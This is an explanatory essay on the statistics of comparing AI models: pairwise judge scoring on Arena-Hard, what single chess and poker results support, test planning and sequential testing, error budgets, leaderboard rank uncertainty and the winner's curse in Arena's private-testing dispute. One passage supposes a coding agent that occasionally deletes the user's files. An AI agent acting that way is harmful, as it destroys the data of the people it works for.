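Direct comparison may be worth some of the extra money. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports that a judge's pairwise verdicts are statistically better behaved than scores given to answers one at a time, but the verdicts are still imprecise. On the benchmark Arena-Hard, a judge compares each model with a fixed baseline on 500 questions. With one judge, an evaluator could reliably detect only differences in win rate of about 10 points or more. Of 53 published improvements in win rate on such benchmarks, 37 were too small to detect with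 one judge.

Evaluators can get more from each comparison by recording how strongly the judge prefers one answer. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) used a judge that rates its preference for model A from 0 to 1, and tested three ways of entering these numbers into the Bradley-Terry model. The hard version counts anything above 0.5 as a win, the rounded version treats 0.475 to 0.525 as a tie, and the soft version uses the number itself as a fraction of a win. The soft version gave the most accurate rankings. If the judge's preferences for A on three questions are 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10, A wins 2–1 under the hard version but loses 1.2–1.8 under the soft one. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) also replaces the hard labels without changing the rating model. Its method works for panels too, where the label can be the share of judges who chose A.

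These numbers may measure the judge's confidence more than the size of the win. If two answers are identical except that one misspells a name, a judge can be 99% sure which is better even though the difference is tiny. To learn how much better an answer is, the evaluator has to ask the judge for that directly.

### How Arena-Hard weights strong verdicts

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from 500 difficult requests by Chatbot Arena users. The judge compares a model's answer with one from an early version of GPT-4 and records the size of any win by choosing one of five verdicts: A is much better, A is better, the two are about equal, B is better, or B is much better. It sees each pair in both orders, which gives 1,000 verdicts per model.

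The benchmark's original scoring code then enters each "much better" verdict in the data three times, so that it counts as three wins, and fits a Bradley-Terry model to the result. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) says that penalising big losses more heavily was effective in separating models, but does not derive the number three.

Others score the same five verdicts differently. *SP^2DPO* (2026) counts each win as one and each tie as half, and reports the count of each verdict separately. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* gives the verdicts evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1. Suppose A wins 10 comparisons against B strongly and 40 slightly, while B wins 20 strongly and 30 slightly. The first method ties them at 50 points each, while the second places B ahead, 52.5 to 47.5.

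| Scoring rule | Calculation | A's score |
|---|---|---|
| Every win counts once | 50 / 100 | 50.0% |
| Even scale (1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0) | (10 × 1 + 40 × 0.75 + 30 × 0.25) / 100 | 47.5% |
| Strong wins count three times | (40 + 3 × 10) / (70 + 90) | 43.8% |

The last figure puts model A 44 Elo points behind a model it beats half the time. Arena-Hard presents its scores as win rates against the baseline, but a score calculated this way mixes the frequency of wins with their size, so it doesn't predict how often the model wins.

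### Copied verdicts and narrow intervals

Copying strong verdicts also makes the margin of error too small, because the copies add no new comparisons. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 comparisons and every verdict is a strong one. The code counts each verdict three times, giving A 180 wins in 300. A's score is still 60%, but the standard error calculated from 300 results is 2.8 percentage points instead of the correct 4.9 for 100 verdicts.

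In general, let w be the weight of each verdict. For two evenly matched models, the standard errors are:

treating copies as separate verdicts: 0.5 / √(sum of w)

treating each verdict as one observation: 0.5 × √(sum of w²) / (sum of w)

If 300 of 1,000 verdicts are strong, the weights add up to 1,600 and their squares to 3,400. The first formula gives 1.25 points and the second 1.82, so the true interval is 46% wider. Arena-Hard's code has this problem because it makes the copies before the bootstrap, which then resamples them as if they were independent. The verdicts on the two orders of the same pair are not independent either, since the judge reads the same two answers both times. An evaluator can fix both problems by resampling whole questions with all their verdicts and weights.

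The narrow intervals also make the benchmark's main result look better. LMSYS reported that Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of pairs among 20 leading models, compared with 22.6% for MT-Bench, counting a pair as separated if the two models' confidence intervals did not overlap. Some of that advantage must come from Arena-Hard having more prompts (500, compared with MT-Bench's 160), but some may come from the copying. Arena-Hard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, 0.94, doesn't depend on the intervals.

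The same mistake can occur without graded verdicts when several people judge one battle and each judgement enters the fit separately. *CoArena* (2026), which describes a system for comparing AI agents, enters the judges' consensus once, so a battle with three judges does not get triple weight.

### When a large margin misleads

A judge may call an answer much better because it is longer or better presented. LMSYS tested this by telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain things in as much detail as possible. The model's score against the GPT-4 baseline rose from 28.0% to 40.8% with Claude 3 Opus as the judge, and from 23.2% to 29.9% with GPT-4 Turbo. Telling the model to be chatty also made its answers longer but hardly changed its scores, so the judges may have rewarded useful detail as well as length.

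A preference for good formatting would still affect the results if the evaluator went back to bare wins. When two answers are nearly equal, formatting can decide the winner, and a bare win counts that result in full while "slightly better" counts it for less. When one answer is clearly right, formatting can't change the winner but might turn "better" into "much better". Whether grading makes the bias larger or smaller therefore depends on which kind of question is more common. Either way, the evaluator can add style terms to a model of margins, as Arena does for votes.

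Raters also use the scale differently. LMSYS found that Claude 3 Opus tended not to rate any answer significantly better and to treat errors in code and mathematics as minor, while GPT-4 Turbo marked answers down heavily for them. Their verdicts were within one step of each other 80% of the time. If an evaluator pools such judges under Arena-Hard's rule, a judge that always gives strong verdicts has three times the influence of one that never does, whether or not it is more accurate.

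A better method is to estimate each rater's threshold for a strong verdict:

log-odds(rater k calls A much better) = s_A − s_B − u_k

If A leads by 0.5, a rater with a threshold u of 1 calls A much better 38% of the time, and a rater with a threshold of 3 does so 8% of the time. Fitting a separate threshold for each rater can account for this difference and recover the same lead from both. Like the models of rater reliability, this method needs many verdicts from each identified rater.

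A single very bad result can dominate an average. Suppose A beats B by 1 point on each of nine tasks, but on the tenth A's program crashes and it loses by 9. The average margin is zero, although A won nine of the ten tasks and its median margin is +1. Arena-Hard's five verdicts limit this effect, because even an empty reply can count as at most three losses.

Margins can lose their statistical advantage when extreme results are common. The factor of 1.57 assumes that margins follow a normal distribution, which fits football well. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and more extreme values, an analyst comparing near-equal sides needs twice as many games when averaging margins as when counting wins.

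But an evaluator shouldn't discard a disastrous result just because it is extreme. A coding agent that usually writes slightly better programs but occasionally deletes the user's files may well be the worse choice, and a win count wouldn't show that. The evaluator can rerun the failed task several times and read the logs. If the agent deletes files again, the evaluator should count the loss at full size. If the failure came from a time limit in the harness, it is a setup problem, and the evaluator should fix the limit and repeat the test for both models.

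## What one comparison result supports

When model A beats model B, a reader may want to know the chance that A is the stronger model. In the first few calculations, "stronger" means only that A would win more than half of a long series under the same conditions. These calculations therefore account only for luck, and setup advantages and evaluator preferences come later.

### One vote

Suppose an evaluator knows nothing about A and B beforehand, so each is equally likely to be the stronger and each has an even chance of winning a vote. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

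P(A is stronger, given that A won) = P(A is stronger and wins) / P(A wins)

Let W be the stronger model's chance of winning, averaged over all the gaps that seemed possible before the vote. The top of the fraction is 0.5 × W and the bottom is 0.5, so the answer is W. If the evaluator knew the models were exactly 100 Elo points apart, but not which was stronger, the winner of one vote would be the stronger model 64% of the time.

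The size of the gap is usually unknown too. For the table, we assume that A's lead over B follows a bell curve centred on zero, with the standard deviation in the first column.

| Typical gap (Elo points) | Chance that the winner is stronger | Best estimate of the winner's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 53.4% | 3 points |
| 100 | 60.9% | 27 points |
| 200 | 69.5% | 91 points |

The first row fits a comparison between two leading chatbots. In the worked example that LMArena published with its rating code, seven consecutively ranked models, from o3 to Gemini 2.5 Flash, are within 18 points of each other. The last row is closer to a comparison between a leading model and an old or small one.

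### A four-game match

In August 2025, Kaggle's Game Arena held a knockout chess tournament for eight language models. OpenAI's o3 won all three of its matches 4–0, including the final against xAI's Grok 4, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*.

Under a flat prior, every win rate for o3 against Grok from 0% to 100% is equally likely before the match. After o3 wins all four games, the chance that its true win rate is below one half is 0.5⁵, or 1 in 32, so the probability that o3 is the better player is about 97%.

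In Elo terms, though, a flat prior assumes typical gaps of about 315 points. A more cautious analyst might start as if each model had already won ten games against the other, which implies typical gaps of about 80 points. The flat prior corresponds to one imagined win each, so the same formula covers both cases. If a and b are the two sides' wins, with the imagined ones included, then:

P(o3 is better) = chance of at most a − 1 heads in a + b − 1 coin tosses

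With the flat prior, a is 5 and b is 1, and the formula gives 97% again. With the cautious prior, a is 14 and b is 10, and the probability is 80%. Under that prior, o3 would have needed nine straight wins to reach 95%.

Anyone judging by the earlier rounds would probably have picked Grok. Pinhata (2025), in *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*, thought Grok had played the best chess of the quarterfinals. The scores didn't distinguish the winners, because all four quarterfinals ended 4–0. O3's win also revealed little about its chess, because its opponent, Kimi K2, forfeited every game within eight moves. Under the tournament's rules, a model forfeited a game if it failed four times in a row to make a legal move.

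Grok lost its queen repeatedly in the final, according to the BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament*. Grok was presumably the same model as two days before, so luck and a stronger opponent are more likely explanations than the tiredness or nerves that might make a human play like that.

The organisers planned to base the ranking on many more matches than the knockout included. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* described the knockout as a sample of the matches and promised a leaderboard based on more than a hundred matches between every pair of models. The organisers later gave the number as "40+". In the resulting list, which Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025) reprinted, o3 has an estimated human rating of 1686 and Grok 4 has 1395.

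With a 291-point advantage, o3 should score 84% against Grok. Ignoring draws, a player with that advantage would win all four games of a match about half the time, so the result of the final was unremarkable. Forty games at that score would have a standard error of about 75 Elo points, so the gap is nearly four standard errors from zero. The ratings may include the exhibition games, but those games can't account for much of the gap.

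The flat prior did better here than the cautious one. After the final, o3's estimated chance of winning the next game was 83% under the flat prior, compared with 58% under the cautious prior. Language models in 2025 differed enormously in chess ability, and some could barely finish a game. The flat prior would be a poor choice for a vote between two leading chatbots.

Short matches are still common in newer rankings. On ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort is rated 2243 after 13 games, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is rated 2178 after 18. Each rating has a standard error of 105 points, so the 65-point gap has a standard error of 148, and the chance that Carbon is really ahead is about 67%. The ranking also places Carbon lower at high effort than at low effort, but the high-effort rating has a standard error of 241 points.

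ChessBenchLLM at least publishes these errors. It uses Glicko-2, a rating system related to Elo that tracks the uncertainty of each player's rating. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a study that compared rating systems for AI models and found Glicko the most consistent when models had played unequal numbers of games. Jason Mars, one of the researchers, warned that beating a grandmaster would not make a new model the best, because it takes many games to know which model is better.

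### Five days of poker

Thousands of games can also be too few. In PokerBattle.ai, a play-money event in 2025, nine language models played no-limit Texas Hold'em for five days with blinds of $10 and $20. Each started with $100,000 and played up to 3,799 hands. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* gives the top three models' profits, which are easier to compare with other poker results when expressed in big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100).

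| Model | Profit | Profit in bb/100 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | $36,691 | 48.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $33,641 | 44.3 |
| Grok | $28,796 | 37.9 |

O3 finished $3,050 ahead of Claude, or 4.0 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). To judge that lead, we need to know how much luck affects poker results. Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015), in *Beyond Chance?*, studied a year of real-money online games. They took the best and worst 1% of players from the first six months, drew random hands that each group had played in the next six, and compared the winnings. The better group won by 21.2 bb/100 on average, but it was behind in 29% of 1,000-hand samples and 4% of 10,000-hand samples.

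Those two percentages give the standard deviation. On a bell curve, 29% of results fall more than 0.55 standard deviations below the mean. The standard error over 1,000 hands is therefore 21.2/0.55, or about 38 bb/100. Multiplying by √10 gives a standard deviation of 121 bb for the difference between two players over 100 hands. The 10,000-hand figure leads to the same number. For 3,799 hands, the standard error is:

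121 / √37.99 = 19.6 bb/100

O3's lead over Claude is 0.2 standard errors. Under a flat prior, the chance that o3 was the better player in this game is only 58%. Its lead over Grok is larger, but still only about half a standard error.

The players in that study were people, mostly at tables of about six, while the models sat nine to a table. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figure. The study's 121 bb corresponds to about 86 bb for each player. *Variance*, by the professional player Phil Galfond, uses 70 bb in an example, which would raise the probability only to 60%. The true figure for these models may well be higher than 86 bb. In one hand described in van der Hoeven's *LLMs Sit Down at the Poker Table*, Gemini 2.5 Pro put 500 big blinds ($10,000) into a pot against o3, more than three times o3's final lead over Claude.

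If o3 were 4 bb/100 better than Claude, a lead of that size would become statistically significant only after about 350,000 hands. Provost and colleagues report a 150,000-hand match in which GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot, an earlier champion program, by 19.4 bb/100, with a margin of error of ±4.1. That match was about 40 times as long as PokerBattle.ai, yet its margin of error was still as large as the gap between o3 and Claude. Methods that subtract luck, such as AIVAT, would reduce the number of hands needed.

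We can, however, be fairly confident from this event that o3 was a winning player against these opponents. With a standard deviation of 86 bb, o3's own profit has a standard error of about 14 bb/100, so it finished 3.5 standard errors above breaking even.

Meta's Llama 4 made winning much easier for the other eight models. It lost its entire $100,000, or $12,500 for each of them if split equally. According to Van der Hoeven, they adjusted by playing more hands against Llama, which drew the stronger models into large pots with each other. The ranking therefore partly measures which models were best at winning chips from one very weak player, and it might have been different without Llama.

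### Planning a test in advance

An evaluator who can choose the number of votes should start from the smallest gap worth detecting. If A wins a share p of n decisive votes, its lead is significant at the usual 5% level when p − 0.5 exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Solving for n gives:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

The middle column below applies this formula to the win rate for each gap.

| Gap (Elo points) | Votes for an observed gap of this size to be significant | Votes for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size |
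|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,600 | 9,500 |
| 20 | 1,160 | 2,400 |
| 50 | 184 | 376 |
| 100 | 45 | 92 |
| 200 | 11 | 21 |

The last column is about twice as large because it allows for luck making the observed gap smaller than the true one. Suppose A really is 100 points stronger and the evaluator collects 45 votes. About half the time, the observed gap will be smaller than 100 points and the result won't be significant. The test therefore has a power, or chance of detecting a true difference, of only about 50%. To reach 80% power, the evaluator replaces 1.96 in the formula with 1.96 + 0.84.

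For small gaps, the number of votes is roughly (680/gap)² in the middle column and (970/gap)² in the last. These figures exclude ties. If a quarter of votes are ties, collecting 9,500 decisive votes takes about 12,700 votes in total.

### Testing until the answer is clear

Fixing the number of votes in advance can be wasteful, because a large difference may be obvious long before the end. Stockfish's developers instead use a sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which decides after each result whether to continue. As Danny Hammer's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* explains, the evaluator first chooses two hypotheses about the gap. H0 might be that the models are equal, and H1 that A is 100 Elo points stronger. Each result then adds to a running total, the log-likelihood ratio (LLR):

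LLR = sum of ln(P(result under H1) / P(result under H0))

Under H1, A wins 64% of votes, and under H0 it wins 50%. Each win for A adds ln(0.64/0.50), or 0.25, to a running total, and each loss adds ln(0.36/0.50), or −0.33. If the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of error in each direction, the test stops in favour of H1 when the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05), which is 2.94, and in favour of H0 when it reaches −2.94. Twelve straight wins at the start would be enough to stop in favour of H1. If one of the hypotheses is true, the test takes about 70 votes on average, roughly half as many as a fixed test with the same error rates.

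Chess developers look for much smaller gains. In Hammer's example, H0 is a gain of 0 points and H1 a gain of 5. The test ended after 4,186 games, when the LLR reached 2.90, just over the limit of 2.89 (this test allowed a higher risk of missing a real improvement). The new version had won 1,197 games, lost 1,030 and drawn 1,959, for an estimated gain of 13.9 points, give or take 7.6.

Passing the test means the results fit a gain of 5 points much better than a gain of zero. It doesn't establish the size of the gain, and Hammer warns readers not to rely on the estimate. If the true gain were 2.5 points, halfway between the two hypotheses, the test would tend to run longest and could end in a pass or a fail.

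Stockfish's testing system, Fishtest, scores games in swapped pairs, so its developers don't know in advance how often each of the five possible results should occur. Fishtest therefore uses a generalised SPRT, which estimates these frequencies from the games. It sets the two hypotheses in "normalised Elo", a scale that accounts for how much results vary from game to game. The expected length of a test then depends only on the chosen hypotheses, not on how often the engines draw or which openings they play.

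### Why stopping when ahead misleads

An SPRT sets its stopping rule in advance, unlike an evaluator who watches the results and stops when they look good. Suppose A and B are equally strong, and A's developer stops collecting votes as soon as A is ahead. A has a 92% chance of being ahead at some point in the first 100 votes. If the developer always waited for all 100, A would be ahead only 46% of the time.

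Requiring a significant lead doesn't solve the problem, because one could appear by luck at each check. These are the approximate chances that two equal models will appear significantly different at least once if the evaluator checks at regular intervals.

| Number of checks | Chance of a false "significant" result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

An SPRT allows constant checking. Its upper limit of 2.94 is the natural logarithm of 19, so to reach it, the results must be 19 times as likely under H1 as under H0. If H0 is true, that ratio averages 1 at every stage of the test. Because the ratio is also never negative, it has at most a 1 in 19 chance of ever reaching 19.

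The estimated gap can still be too large after an SPRT, because a lucky run reaches the limit sooner than an unlucky one. Fishtest corrects for this with a formula that treats the running total as a random walk. A reader can't make such a correction from the final score alone, without knowing why the test stopped. "A won 30 votes to 18" is much better evidence if the evaluator had planned 48 votes than if the evaluator stopped at 48 because A's lead looked convincing.

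### The full error budget

So far, these calculations have assumed that only luck changes from one test to another. To claim that A would also beat B with other prompts or other judges, the evaluator has to include the variation they cause. For two models of similar strength, the standard error of the gap in Elo points is roughly:

total standard error = √(347²/n + c²/S + j²/J)

The first term is sampling error, where n is the number of votes and 347 points is the standard error from a single vote. In the second term, c is the standard deviation of the gap across setups, such as different prompts or harnesses, and S is the number of setups tested. In the third term, j is the standard deviation of the gap across judges or groups of voters, and J is the number of judges or groups that took part. The formula assumes that the votes are spread evenly over all combinations of setup and judge.

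Suppose A leads B by 40 points. The gap typically shifts by 20 points between setups and 25 points between judges (invented figures).

| Test | Sampling error | Setup error | Evaluator error | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 votes, one setup, one judge | 11.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| 100,000 votes, one setup, one judge | 1.1 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 32.0 |
| 1,000 votes, four setups, five judges | 11.0 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 18.6 |

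In the first test, A leads by 3.6 standard errors counting only sampling error, but by just 1.2 with the full error budget, which is not significant. Collecting a hundred times as many votes barely reduces the total error, because the test still uses one setup and one judge. Such a test can't establish a general lead of less than about 63 points with any number of votes. The third test uses no more votes than the first, but its total error is little more than half as large, so A leads by 2.2 standard errors.

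The remaining error can help the evaluator decide what to do next. In the third test, the three error terms are nearly equal, so collecting more data for each would help somewhat. In the second, extra votes would add almost nothing.

The sampling term also assumes a new question for every vote, because repeated judgements on the same questions don't reduce data noise.

Evaluators rarely know c and j beforehand. They can estimate both by repeating a comparison in several setups and checking whether the gap varies more than sampling error would explain, as it did when the ranking of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra reversed between harnesses. With four or five setups, the estimates are rough, and so is the total error calculated from them.

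The formula accounts only for differences between judges, not a bias they share. If all five judges favour long answers and this gives A an average of 15 extra points, the estimate will be 15 points too high, and the standard error won't reflect this.

### Wording the claim

A more general claim has to include more of the budget. A company that will always use the prompt and judge from the first test can ignore the setup and evaluator terms and say that A leads by 40 points, give or take 22. If the claim covers other prompts and judges of the same kind, the margin of error rises to 66 points.

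A careful claim about a comparison result identifies the exact models and their settings, the task, and the match conditions. It should also have a date, since a result for one version may not apply to the next. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reported that two newer Google models held the top places on the chess leaderboard six months after o3's win.

| Result | Claim it supports | Claim that goes too far |
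|---|---|---|
| One vote for A over B | One user preferred A's answer | A is the better model |
| o3 beat Grok 4 by 4–0 | o3 was probably the better player in Game Arena's text-only chess in August 2025 | o3 reasons better than Grok 4 |
| o3 finished $3,050 ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Both made large profits against these opponents, and either could be the better player | o3 is the best poker player of the nine |

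TechRadar wrote that o3 won PokerBattle.ai by playing the most consistent game. Consistency can't explain why o3 finished above Claude if the order of the two was mostly luck, though it may be a fair description of how o3 played. Victoria Livschitz, a poker player who analysed the hands, considered 3,800 too few for firm conclusions about poker strength, according to van der Hoeven. She used them to look for patterns in how the models played, such as misread cards and a lack of planned bluffs. Such mistakes are visible in the records of individual hands, regardless of which model wins the money.

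Two competitors may still differ in skill when a match shows no statistically significant difference between them. The University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship* describes a match between two professionals and a group of programs called Polaris. Over 3,990 duplicated hands, the professionals finished $395 ahead, and the organisers found no statistically significant difference in skill. The organisers' later analysis of the decisions suggested that the programs may have played slightly better.

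## Confidence in a leaderboard rank and the effect of selecting winners

A model's rank depends on every other model's rating as well as its own, so the rank can be very uncertain even when the model's rating is fairly precise. In mid-November 2026, Arena rated Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1,485 and ranked it 24th. The rating had a margin of error of only 10 points, but so many models had similar ratings that Kimi's true rank could have been anywhere from 9th to 50th. Gemini 4 Carbon, at the top of the table, had the same margin, but ratings there were further apart, so its true rank could only have been between 1st and 3rd.

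### How Arena calculates a rank spread

Arena sorts models by rating to give each one a unique rank. It then uses their 95% confidence intervals to calculate the rank spread:

best rank = 1 + number of other models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit

worst rank = 1 + number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit

The best rank assumes that the model's true rating is at the top of its interval and every other model's is at the bottom. The worst rank assumes the opposite. Here are the results for four invented models:

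| Model | Rating | Interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,500 ± 6 | 1,494–1,506 | 1–2 |
| B | 1,492 ± 5 | 1,487–1,497 | 1–3 |
| C | 1,488 ± 4 | 1,484–1,492 | 2–3 |
| D | 1,470 ± 8 | 1,462–1,478 | 4 |

C can't be first, because A's lower limit (1,494) is above C's upper limit (1,492). A and B both have upper limits above 1,484, so C could be as low as third.

Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. A and C are tied under this rule because either could be second, even though A's whole confidence interval is above C's.

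Overlapping confidence intervals don't prove that two models are equal. A and B are 8 points apart, with 95% margins of 6 and 5 points, so their intervals overlap. But if their errors are independent, the 95% margin for the gap is √(6² + 5²), or 7.8 points, so the gap is statistically significant. The intervals would separate only if the gap were more than 6 + 5, or 11 points.

The same thing happens near the top of Arena's table for mid-November:

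| Rank | Model | Rating | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder | 1,511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| 24 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1,485 ± 10 | 3,995 | 9–50 |

The confidence intervals of Gemini 4 Carbon and Meta's Muse Wonder overlap by a point, but the 15-point gap between the models is larger than the gap's margin of error, which is about 12 points. Carbon's 4-point lead over Argon is well within its 11-point margin of error, so either could be the stronger model.

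In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) calculate ranks from confidence intervals for the differences between models. They widen these intervals so that all of them are correct at once 95% of the time. Otherwise, a ranking that depends on hundreds of comparisons would probably contain some false differences. They also let ratings vary with prompt length. In a comparison of five older models, the range of possible ranks for GPT-4 was narrow for short prompts and wider for long ones.

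Another approach is to estimate the probability of each rank. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, did this for 173 coding systems on SWE-bench Verified by repeatedly resampling its tasks and re-ranking the systems. Two systems built on Claude Opus 4.5 tied for first with 79.2%. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-placed system came first in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues put 13 systems in the leading group when they used 80% intervals for the ranks, and 24 when they used 95% intervals.

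### Changing first place by removing two votes

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines how few votes must be deleted to change which model ranks first. In a set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, deleting two (0.003%) was enough for one version of GPT-4 to overtake another.

Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so Huang and colleagues start with the two models closest in rating and estimate how much each vote affects the gap between them. They then delete the most influential votes and refit the ratings to check whether the order has changed. Any change they report is therefore certain, but the method can miss others.

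The two votes were losses by the second-placed model to Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 43rd and 45th. Deleting such upsets has an unusually large effect because a Bradley-Terry fit matches each model's predicted wins to its actual wins. If a model loses a battle that it had a 95% chance of winning, deleting that battle takes 0.95 off its predicted total and nothing off its actual total. The fit then raises the model's rating to make the totals match. Deleting a loss to an equal opponent takes only 0.5 off the predicted total, so the rating rises less.

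Deleting two votes can change first place only when the leaders are almost level, because each vote has a tiny effect on a rating. Suppose a model has fought 5,000 battles with about a 70% chance of winning each. Deleting one of its losses raises its rating by about 0.16 Elo points, so two deletions could overturn a lead of about 0.3 points. The standard error of the rating would be about 5 points.

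| Data | Results deleted to change first place | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena, judge model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, judge model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

On MT-bench, Huang and colleagues had to delete 92 human votes before Claude-v1 overtook GPT-4. They suggest that MT-bench's ranking is more robust because it uses expert voters and 80 carefully written questions. That may be part of the reason, but the benchmark also has only six models, and a leader that is well ahead is harder to overtake regardless of who votes. The basketball result also shows that a ranking can be fragile without careless voters, since points decide each game.

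This test is designed to find the votes whose deletion would change the ranking most, whereas sampling error describes how results would vary with another random batch of votes. When Huang and colleagues deleted 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, about 575 each time, the top model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. In all the other datasets, the top model stayed first in every trial.

The test shows that the ranking would have given a buyer almost no reason to prefer the first model to the second. It doesn't show that the two votes were mistakes or that the second-placed model was better, because anyone can reverse a close result by removing evidence for one side. The test also gives an idea of how few votes it might take to manipulate a close ranking. Confidence intervals don't show this because they assume that nobody is choosing votes for their effect.

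Using confidence intervals to rank the models made first place harder to change. When Huang and colleagues counted every model that no other model clearly beat as tied for first, they had to delete 29 votes to change that group.

### The winner's curse

A model in first place is likely to have been lucky, because luck helped to put it there. Statisticians call the resulting overestimate the winner's curse. Suppose a company enters 27 equally good versions of a model, and each version's rating has a standard error of 5 points. The version with the largest chance error finishes first. The probability that one version's error is less than x standard errors is Φ(x), the share of a bell curve below x. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 27 are below x is:

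P(largest error is below x) = Φ(x)²⁷

This reaches 50% when x is about 1.95. The largest error averages slightly more, 2.00 standard errors, so the winner's rating is on average 10 points too high.

| Equally good versions | Expected largest error, in standard errors | Expected overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 4.2 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 points |
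| 27 | 2.00 | 10.0 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11.2 points |

A 95% confidence interval around the winner's rating contains its true rating only about half the time, because the chance that the largest of 27 errors is below 1.96 standard errors is 0.975²⁷, or about 50%.

In practice, the versions usually differ in quality, and then some of the winner's lead is real. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of τ and the standard error is σ, the winner is expected to score 2.00 × √(τ² + σ²) above the average version. By the formula for regression to the mean, the real share of that lead is τ²/(τ² + σ²). With 27 versions and a standard error of 5 points:

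| Standard deviation of true ratings | Winner's expected lead over the average version | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 points | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| 12 points | 26 | 22 | 4 |

When the versions differ more, testing many of them gains the company more points, but fewer of those points come from luck.

### The dispute over private testing

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accused Arena of giving large companies this kind of advantage. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard. The team combined data on two million battles and 243 models and found that companies could test several unreleased versions under codenames, then publish the score of just one. They identified 27 such versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Meta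 had another 16 on Arena's vision leaderboard.

Arena replied that any developer could privately test multiple versions of a model, and that larger companies submit more models because they build more. It added that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models that year, more than it had helped xAI or OpenAI test. Private testing was not secret, since Arena had published a policy on unreleased models in March 2024. But Arena also promised in its reply to state explicitly that every developer may test multiple versions, which suggests that the policy had not made this clear. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs.

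The two sides disagreed most about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for their simulation. In one passage, testing 10 versions adds about 100 points, while in another, testing 20 adds about 50. In Arena's simulation, testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes added about 11 points.

The formula for equally good versions supports Arena's estimate. Models with about 3,000 votes on the current leaderboard have margins of about 11 points, or a standard error of 5.6. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good versions with that standard error would be overrated by about 2.25 × 5.6, or 13 points. For the highest-scoring of 20 versions to gain 50 points, the versions' scores would need a standard deviation of 27 points. That is roughly five times the sampling error, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences between the versions. Arena's technical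 note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes this objection and adds that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

Arena is therefore right that luck alone can't produce a gain of 50 or 100 points. But its note goes too far in calling the effect negligible, since in mid-November 2026 another 11 points would have moved the model in 16th place up to about eighth. Real differences between versions can also make a ranking unfair. If two companies are equally good at building models, but one picks the best of 27 versions and the other can test only one, the first will usually rank higher. Its users get a better model, at least as judged by Arena's voters, but the rank partly reflects how much testing each company could do.

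Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped. The gap is only about 1.1 standard errors, and luck often produces a difference of that size. This supports the researchers' argument as well as Arena's, because a company that published only the higher score would still have gained places by luck. In a second test, two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors, which suggests a real difference.

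### Unequal sampling and retired models

Arena doesn't show every model equally often. Single models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the maximum for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience.

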